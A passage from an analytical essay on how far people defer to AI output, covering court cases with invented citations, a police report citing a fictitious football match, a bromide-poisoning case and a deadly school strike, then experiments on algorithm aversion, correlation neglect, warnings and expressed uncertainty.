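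Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He added that he would have seen the matter differently if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so the false citations probably didn't change the outcome for Mata.

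Schwartz's explanation fits the idea that people trust chatbots partly because they resemble search engines. But he gave it while facing punishment, when an honest misunderstanding was his best defence. His explanation also fits the first filing better than the second, which he made after the other side told the court it couldn't find the cases.

Courts have since found many more invented citations. The standard count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about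 five a day in 2026.

More people use AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, so the rise doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because it should also have turned up many more old examples. That argument is only partly convincing, since few people have a reason to recheck the citations in a lawsuit that ended in 2023.

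Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses false citations that no judge mentioned. It probably also favours errors that are easy to spot, such as invented cases. A search can expose those, but somebody has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't support the argument. Specialised legal research tools make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in older versions of these tools.

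Hicks reports that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Without a chatbot, they may have no legal argument at all, and they may not know where to check a citation. Lawyers are trained to check citations, but some still don't. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI-related problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

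These totals don't measure deference, as another of the 25 cases shows. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal severely criticised the officer, but the problem was his request rather than trust in a false answer.

A person can also rely on generative AI without opening a chatbot. In autumn 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory".

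### A football match that never happened

West Midlands Police also took some time to establish where a false claim had come from. In October 2025, on police advice, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. A police report on the risk of disorder referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but the two clubs had never played each other.

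An officer preparing the report had first searched a system that British police forces use to share intelligence about football matches, but had found nothing relevant. That should have been a warning, because the match had supposedly taken place in London recently. Checking West Ham's published results or calling the police in London would have exposed the error. The false match still went into the report, which went to the group of local officials who decided on the ban.

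When members of Parliament asked about the match, the force first attributed it to "social media scraping". In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that an officer had found it through Google and that the force did not use AI. Days later he corrected this in a letter, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot and that he had previously thought it came from a Google search. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that week.

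The confusion about Google may have come from poor record-keeping or from an attempt to make the mistake sound more ordinary. It may also have been sincere, since someone who gets an answer from Copilot could easily describe that as looking something up online. The force gave Parliament two wrong accounts before it identified the source. Anyone who relied on those accounts would have found the error harder to trace.

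The false match probably did not cause the ban. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, including exaggerated claims about violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. He concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. An officer who expects trouble has little reason to question a report of an earlier match. The AI's error fitted the conclusion the force wanted, so automation bias and confirmation bias would have led to the same result.

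### A substitute for salt

Harm to health is hard to trace to a chatbot, because doctors seldom know what a patient read before falling ill. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes an exception, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online.

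Three months later he went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, tried to leave, and was held involuntarily for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common when medicines contained bromide. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

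A pharmacist, a doctor or an ordinary web search about eating sodium bromide could have warned him. The man had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as a personal experiment, which may have made him less inclined to ask. The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and said that context mattered, but didn't give a specific health warning or ask why they wanted to know. They suspected that the answer the man had read concerned another use, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT's statement may have been true in its context, and the mistake was applying it to food.

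The poisoning is well established, since a laboratory measured the bromide. The evidence about the chatbot's role is weaker, because it depends on the recollection of a man who had just recovered from psychosis. In the trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier, by contrast, the researchers knew exactly what the chatbot had recommended, but the patients were fictitious.

### The strike on a school in Minab

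The most serious allegation concerns the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

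Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

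These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Software can process an old record correctly and still present a school as a military target, and people can rely too much on that result even though the fault lies in the data. Amodei's point that a human decides doesn't rule out overreliance either, since a human decides with every decision aid. The human is a useful check only if they have the time and the information to disagree. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people work on them at once and may have prepared some of them long before.

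Nobody outside the investigation yet knows whether Maven recommended the school, what it displayed about the building or who reviewed it. Planners working without AI from the same outdated intelligence might have made the same mistake, perhaps more slowly. The reports justify investigating overreliance, but they don't yet establish that it caused the deaths.

### What cases can and cannot show

Errors usually become public when one person acts on them without noticing and someone else catches them later. If a lawyer checks ChatGPT's citations and deletes a false one, no court records it, and omitting such cases makes AI look more dangerous than it is. False statements that every reader believes also go unrecorded, which makes AI look safer than it is. Nobody can calculate an error rate from 2,184 court cases without knowing how many people used the same tools without incident. For the same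 reason, the error rate of AI summaries can't be calculated from the mistakes that people post online.

It is also hard to tell from individual incidents whether people were deferring, careless or overworked. LoDuca signed a brief full of invented cases because he trusted Schwartz, and he might have done the same if Schwartz had taken the cases from an unreliable textbook. Before blaming deference to AI in particular, we would want to know whether the same people check other sources more carefully. A court could investigate this by randomly sampling filings prepared with and without AI and finding out how many of the citations someone had looked up before filing. The accounts of the people involved are unlikely to settle the question. They may misremember what they checked, like the pilots who remembered warning signs that had not been there, and those facing punishment have a reason to choose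 the most forgivable explanation.

Even when an error is clear, it may have caused little of the harm that followed. Mata's claim was too late whatever his lawyers cited, and Birmingham would probably have barred the Maccabi supporters even without the imaginary match. Horizon's errors, by contrast, created the shortfalls for which subpostmasters went to prison.

But real-world cases can reveal behaviour that the experiments have mostly left out. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people accepted a wrong answer, not whether they would defend it when challenged. The Post Office defended Horizon's figures for years against people who insisted they had stolen nothing, and Mata's lawyers stood by the court decisions they had cited after their opponents couldn't find them. By then, both had more to lose by admitting the error than when they first accepted the output. Participants who answer a few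 questions and go home have no such reason to persist.

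## When is deferring reasonable, and when do people defer too little?

Courts and inquiries examine deference only after it has gone wrong, so they don't see the driver who follows a navigation app to the right address, or the person who believes a chatbot about something true. To judge whether people defer too much, we have to count those cases too, along with cases where someone rejected good advice.

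### The case for deferring

Suppose a person can answer 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly (an invented figure) and a chatbot can answer 91, the accuracy Oumi measured for Google's AI Overviews in February 2026. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 42 questions, and the chatbot will be right on about 87% of those. Always following the chatbot would reduce the person's mistakes from 40 to 9.

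All 9 of those mistakes count as overreliance under the usual definition. But a person who can't tell which 9 answers are wrong can't do better than to accept every answer. Overriding the chatbot on a hunch would introduce more errors than it fixed, unless the hunches were good.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal, for example in assessing risks. Shaw repeated the point in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, where he called calibration the key issue.

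Some AI systems already outperform skilled people. In one experiment with more than 225 radiologists, an AI system working alone did better than about three quarters of them, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025).

The argument for deferring holds, though, only if the source is usually right about the kind of question being asked and the person lacks better evidence. A good general reputation doesn't guarantee the first condition. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants may have had good reasons to trust chatbots about films, but not about the make of Monica's car. The students in the 1999 flight experiment didn't meet the second condition, because they could see gauges that the experimenters had told them were always right.

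### People who turn down good advice

People can also defer too little, a failing psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether to base their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

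Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. It was also weaker among people who made forecasts for a living, and they were less accurate as a result.

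The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, and their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own opinion to both.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people weigh their own opinion against an AI's. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Beside each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

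People classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. The totals are close because two differences cancel out. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research clearly helped. When the AI was fairly confident (a probability below about 33% or above about 69%), people did worse than if they had followed it.

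They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was most unsure about. Checking less when the AI was confident looks like complacency, but they still overrode it too often.

This may be because people undervalued the AI or because they overvalued what they had found out themselves. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without them. This let them estimate how strongly each source of information moved people's beliefs. People gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people had called definitely false were true.

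The method assumes that the researchers' measures of effort, such as time spent and whether people searched, capture every way that seeing the AI's estimate changed people's own research. If the conclusion is right, telling these people how accurate the AI is would help little, because they already knew that and needed to learn how often their own searches misled them.

Radiologists made the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, even though the AI was better than most of them. Alex Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that they weighed their own reading of an X-ray about correctly but gave the AI too little weight, which he calls "AI neglect". The amateur fact-checkers presumably lacked the years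 of practice that, he suggests, taught radiologists how far to trust their own eyes.

People can fail to benefit from good advice without ignoring it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment (2023)* reports that a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas seeing fact checks written by humans did. But the 90% covers only the false headlines. If a model also casts doubt on true ones, readers who believe everything it writes may be no better at telling the two apart.

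### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Economists call this error correlation neglect. Anyone who reads a misleading web page and then asks a chatbot that draws on the same page can make a similar error by counting the chatbot's agreement as additional evidence.

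Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned this into a model. A person combines two bodies of evidence by adding them up,

$$\hat{\ell} = w_H \ell_H + w_A \ell_A,$$

where $\ell_H$ is the strength of the person's own evidence for an answer, $\ell_A$ is the strength of the AI's, and the $w$'s are the weights the person gives them. An ideal reasoner lowers the weights when the evidence overlaps. Someone who ignores the overlap and takes the AI at face value sets both weights to 1.

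If a person already knows more than half of the AI's evidence and counts it again, a weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that people who double-count always benefit from an AI when its evidence overlaps little with theirs. Distrust can therefore be useful, because people who give the AI less weight also double-count less. The harm is small, though, since by Kong and colleagues' formulas, someone who is right 80% of the time alone and takes the AI at face value would never fall below about 79%.

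Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the chatbots only about 28% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have. If the chatbot's evidence doesn't overlap with the person's own, that is like treating a source that is 95% sure as if it were 70% sure. GPT-4o alone did better than people working with GPT-4o.

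This is surprising given Shaw and Nave's finding that people adopt most of a chatbot's wrong answers, but the estimate depends on the strong assumption that all the information the chatbot has about a question reaches the person. If somebody phrases a question badly and gets a poor reply, the estimate counts the failure as distrust. Correcting the distrust would also have achieved little. In a simulation where people gave the chatbot the best weight, accuracy rose by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

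### Experience with AI

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with moderate knowledge of AI followed its advice most. The experiment's details make it harder to tell who deferred too much.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

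People with the least background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The 16% comes from the end of a fitted curve, where there were few people. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on the index, and the highest observed score was 0.86.

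These rates understate how readily people deferred to the AI, because they include cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the AI disagreed with people half the time, regardless of their skill. A switching rate of 25% then means that people deferred in about half of the disagreements, assuming they seldom switched when the AI agreed with them.

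The AI adviser in Horowitz and Kahn's study was right half the time on a two-way choice, so its advice provided no information. By that standard nobody deferred too little, and the people with the least background deferred more than those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless describe the people with the least background as relatively averse to AI and those in the middle as relatively over-reliant. The respondents didn't know the advice was uninformative, and a well-tested system would normally deserve more trust. Ignoring the advice would hardly have helped them, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

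The experiment shows more about how people differ than about how much they should defer. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. People also switched more often when the description made the adviser sound well tested. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI. So experience may help people choose when to defer, as well as making them defer less.

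### How people can defer too much and too little

These findings conflict partly because researchers count different things. Suppose an AI is right on 91 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person rejects 10 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones. The person has accepted 6 of the AI's 9 errors, or 67%, which looks like serious overreliance. But the person scores only 84, and would have scored 91 by accepting every answer. Researchers who plant errors would report the 67%, while the MIT economists would report the 7 lost points.

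Whether people have an opinion of their own probably best explains the remaining difference in behaviour. The fact-checkers had done some research, the radiologists had read the X-ray, and the participants in *Algorithm aversion* could often back a human forecast, sometimes their own. They all gave the machine too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants mostly had no idea what Monica drives, and they accepted nearly anything. In the aircraft experiment, confidence also made people defer less.

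Seeing an automated system make mistakes also affects whether people defer to it, but less consistently. In *Algorithm aversion*, people who saw a model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even though it performed better than they did. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, however, how often a drawing tool had failed made little difference to how much people bid for it.

If this explanation is right, people should defer too little in their own line of work and too much on subjects they know nothing about. People who use a chatbot in place of search mostly ask about subjects they don't know, and they seldom see its mistakes. But the explanation was put together after the results were known, and some findings don't fit it well, such as physicians giving up their own correct judgment for a computer's wrong advice.

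### When checking is worth the time

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to check it. As noted earlier, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. We can also evaluate a check by how much time it takes to catch one error.

Suppose that a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. (Both numbers are invented.) Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes. If 9 of the answers are wrong, the checks will catch 7.2 errors, at a cost of about 42 minutes each. If only 1 is wrong, they will catch 0.8 of an error on average, so each error caught costs 375 minutes, or more than six hours. In general, the cost is

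$$\frac{t}{e\,s},$$

where $t$ is the time per check, $e$ the share of answers that are wrong and $s$ the share of errors that a check catches.

Someone who would lose an hour by acting on a wrong answer should therefore check the first system but not the second. A traveller looking up a museum's opening times can sensibly stop checking as chatbots improve. But when an error could mean a dangerous combination of medicines, spending six hours on checking for each error caught is still well worthwhile.

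The figures apply if people check answers regardless of how doubtful they look. If a user could pick out 20 answers that contained half of the errors, checking only those would take about 17 minutes per error caught with the less accurate system and 150 with the more accurate one. Chatbots make this kind of selective checking difficult because their right and wrong answers look alike.

### Is a more accurate system more dangerous?

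If people check less as a system improves, its remaining errors might do more harm. The linguist Emily Bender made this argument in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), a newsletter post written when OpenAI and Meta were introducing chatbots for search. She wrote that a system that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and will probably be less able to catch the other 5%.

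To test this argument with numbers, suppose people check 80% of the answers from the worse system and 5% of those from the better one, using the same three-minute checks as before.

| Per 100 answers | Right 50% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 5 |
| Answers people check | 80 | 5 |
| Errors they catch | 32 | 0.2 |
| Errors that survive | 18 | 4.8 |
| Time spent checking | 4 hours | 15 minutes |

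The better system leaves far fewer errors, even though people have almost stopped checking it. With the worse system, 10 errors would remain if people checked every answer. Even if the better system's errors are harder to spot, it matters little, because missing all of them would raise the total only from 4.8 to 5.

The better system would do more harm overall only if people used it almost four times as much, if each remaining error did almost four times as much damage, or if some combination of the two occurred. Greater use is plausible, because hardly anyone would keep consulting a system that was wrong half the time. But more use also brings more right answers, and a fair count of the harm has to subtract the mistakes people would have made with whatever they used instead of the chatbot.

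A better argument for Bender's position is that each error may do more damage when a system is more accurate. Many people might ask a system that is nearly always right about a medicine, though few would ask one that is wrong half the time. They may also act on its errors for longer before anyone notices. If people come to trust a system enough to ask it about drug doses instead of films, the harm per error could easily increase more than fourfold.

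Her argument is also stronger when the two systems are closer in accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time would leave fewer errors than one that is right 95% of the time if people checked more than about 65% of the first system's answers and still checked only 5% of the second's. For that to happen, people would have to suddenly become much less vigilant in response to a small improvement in accuracy.

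An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that people can make worse decisions with a better AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, according to a summary by the business professor Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). According to Agarwal and colleagues, the more precise AI reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%.

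In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, however, people who saw the AI's estimates put in about 10% less effort than people who didn't, but got 72.3% of statements right, compared with 68.9%. Agarwal and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to rise as the AI's estimates became more informative, even though people put in less effort. Better advice can still make people less accurate, but only if their reduced effort lowers accuracy by more than the better advice raises it.

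### What individual good sense leaves out

The calculations so far cover one person at a time, but a habit that is sensible for each person can still be harmful when everyone has it.

Suppose five reviewers vote on yes-or-no questions. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, because the others usually outvote a reviewer who is wrong. If all five start copying an AI that is right 91% of the time, each reviewer becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 91% because they all make the same mistakes.

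They could do better by voting independently and then following the AI unless at least four of them disagreed with it. On the same assumptions, and if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the panel would be right about 97% of the time. Real reviewers share training and sources, so both the loss from copying and the gain from independence would be smaller. But the example shows why a group can have good reason to want its members not to defer to a source that each of them would be right to follow.

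Shared errors are harder to discover as well. A person who doubts a chatbot's answer might ask a friend, who may have asked the same chatbot. If the friend agrees, the person may take this as confirmation and count the same evidence twice. When people make different mistakes, they discover some of them by arguing with each other.

Deferring may also weaken people's ability to check. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance, which raised the concern that repeated deference can make doctors worse at the task without AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the decline. If the effect is real, it reinforces itself. With 9 errors in 100 answers, if someone's checks fall from catching 80% of errors to 40%, catching each error takes 83 minutes of checking instead of 42. They then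 have even less reason to check, and so get less practice. A calculation about whether to check the next answer leaves out this gradual loss of skill.

The case for deferring is weakest for people whose job is to disagree when something is wrong, such as auditors, second readers of medical scans and lawyers who sign a colleague's brief. A reviewer who approves everything from a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. The organisation would get the same results without the reviewer, and might then look for another safeguard.

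One response is to let the AI make some or all of the decisions alone. The most accurate policy in the fact-checking experiment let the AI decide when it was confident and left the uncertain statements to people. This policy was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimates on the uncertain statements made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, even the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

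They acknowledge that society may still prefer humans to make the final decision. One reason besides accuracy is accountability. When critics object that people make mistakes too, Bender points out that people are accountable for what they say. But a signature from someone who always agrees with the machine provides accountability only after the harm is done. An organisation that wants a reviewer to prevent harm has to pay for checks that would waste an ordinary user's time, and it should judge the reviewer by the errors they catch, not by how often they are right.

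## What gets people to check?

A remedy for overreliance should make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. The second condition matters because a reviewer could avoid all wrong answers by rejecting every answer. Many remedies reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, because they make people more suspicious of everything.

Whether general suspicion pays depends on how often the system is wrong. Take yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let $e$ be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is wrong. If a remedy lowers the follow rate for wrong advice by $w$ percentage points and the follow rate for right advice by $r$ points, it raises accuracy only when

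$$e\,w > (1-e)\,r.$$

A remedy that makes people less likely to follow the AI's advice, by the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong, helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where it and the person disagree. A remedy that helped people using a poor chatbot may therefore harm people using a good one.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both rates for three remedies. About 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of objects, such as jellybeans, in two pictures. They gave a first answer, read advice from GPT-4o that was good about half the time and bad the rest, and answered again. Some people got plain advice. For others, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, highlighted in red and pink the words the model had been unsure of, or argued for an answer without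 stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

The reminder did best by this standard, though the improvement only narrowly reached statistical significance. The other two remedies made people follow wrong advice even less, but apparently made them follow right advice less too. By the inequality above, highlighting would help overall only if the AI were wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements, and the implicit answer would help only if it were wrong in more than about 30%. The real thresholds are higher, because these questions had five options and some people who resisted wrong advice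 kept a wrong answer of their own.

With the pictures, none of the remedies clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. The researchers removed the last step of the model's calculation to leave the answer implicit, and many people seem not to have bothered to do it themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. Within a ten-minute session, the same reminder worked on one task but not on another, so a single successful experiment is weak grounds for adopting any of these remedies widely.

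### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

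In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

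| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

On samples the AI labelled correctly, people with and without a warning did about equally well. The warnings in the first two experiments therefore met the standard, but the task made this easy. Everyone could see the cells, and people working alone made few errors on most samples, so ignoring good advice would have led to few extra errors. Someone who ignores a chatbot's correct answer about a medicine may have no other way to work out the answer.

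Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. Their evidence is thin, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, and this appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

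In the third experiment, the general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from those who had not, so the experiment does not show that the warning had a lasting effect. Vicente and Matute argue that it did protect people afterwards, because only those without the warning differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, but that does not test the warning's effect directly. Pooling the two experiments suggests that the warning prevented errors on about 8% of the samples the AI got wrong, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

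In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the notice that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses, and then showed them an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for whichever diagnosis they had rejected. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The notice could not have lowered the rate much, because these students seldom followed the advice even without it. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was neither right nor wrong.

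*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), the most recent review of such experiments, covers 18 studies and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies tested. The warnings in the Princeton thesis on legal advice fit this pattern. The review distinguishes between a warning's effects on whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. In one experiment it cites, by Spearing and colleagues, a message about AI's unreliability lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

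A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can only prompt people to look for evidence. That is easy when the evidence is a picture of cells on the same screen and much harder when it is somewhere on the web. A specific warning, for example that a chatbot often cites real papers that don't support its claims, helps people look where errors are likely. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a general warning can correct following the AI too often, while a specific one can also correct following it on the wrong occasions. Even "20% wrong" was a general warning, because participants did not learn that the AI failed only on narrow majorities of one colour.

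Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that supports this. Descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. But there are few such experiments, and none of the 18 studies compared an error-prone subject with a safer one. Specific warnings could also go out of date when a developer releases a new model, or make people less wary of weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

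### Expressed uncertainty

The most specific warning is one about a single answer, such as "I'm not sure, but". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases on 404 people, using answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The AI was right on four and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase of doubt. For others, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

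| AI's answers | People agreed when right | People agreed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No phrases of doubt | 89% | 67% |
| Half with impersonal phrases | 89% | 60% |
| Half with first-person phrases | 90% | 52% |

People who never saw the AI gave the same wrong answer as the AI 35% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised that rate by about 32 percentage points when the AI expressed no doubt, and by about 17 points when it expressed doubt in first-person phrases. The phrases removed almost half of the AI's harmful influence, with no loss on the questions it got right. That is a very good result by this standard, although it comes from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

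It is also surprising, because the researchers had attached the phrases to right and wrong answers alike. When an individual answer began with a phrase of doubt, people agreed with it less often, even if it was right. In the first-person group, agreement was 3 or 4 points lower for right answers and about 8 points lower for wrong ones. For impersonal phrases, the differences were about 12 and 15 points. The overall figures look better because people in the first-person group were also more careful with the answers that had no phrase. Hearing doubt about some answers may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong about others.

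A phrase expressing doubt should work even better if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer instead of looking it up, depending on how it was introduced. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". So if a model expressed that much doubt about a correct answer, almost everyone would look it up needlessly.

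Interfaces can also show confidence outside the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, reported an experiment from June 2025 in which 5,151 American users of generative AI each read one exchange with a chatbot about the care of a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some were shown a right answer and others a wrong one. Some saw a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, some saw icons for its sources, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and others saw no indicator.

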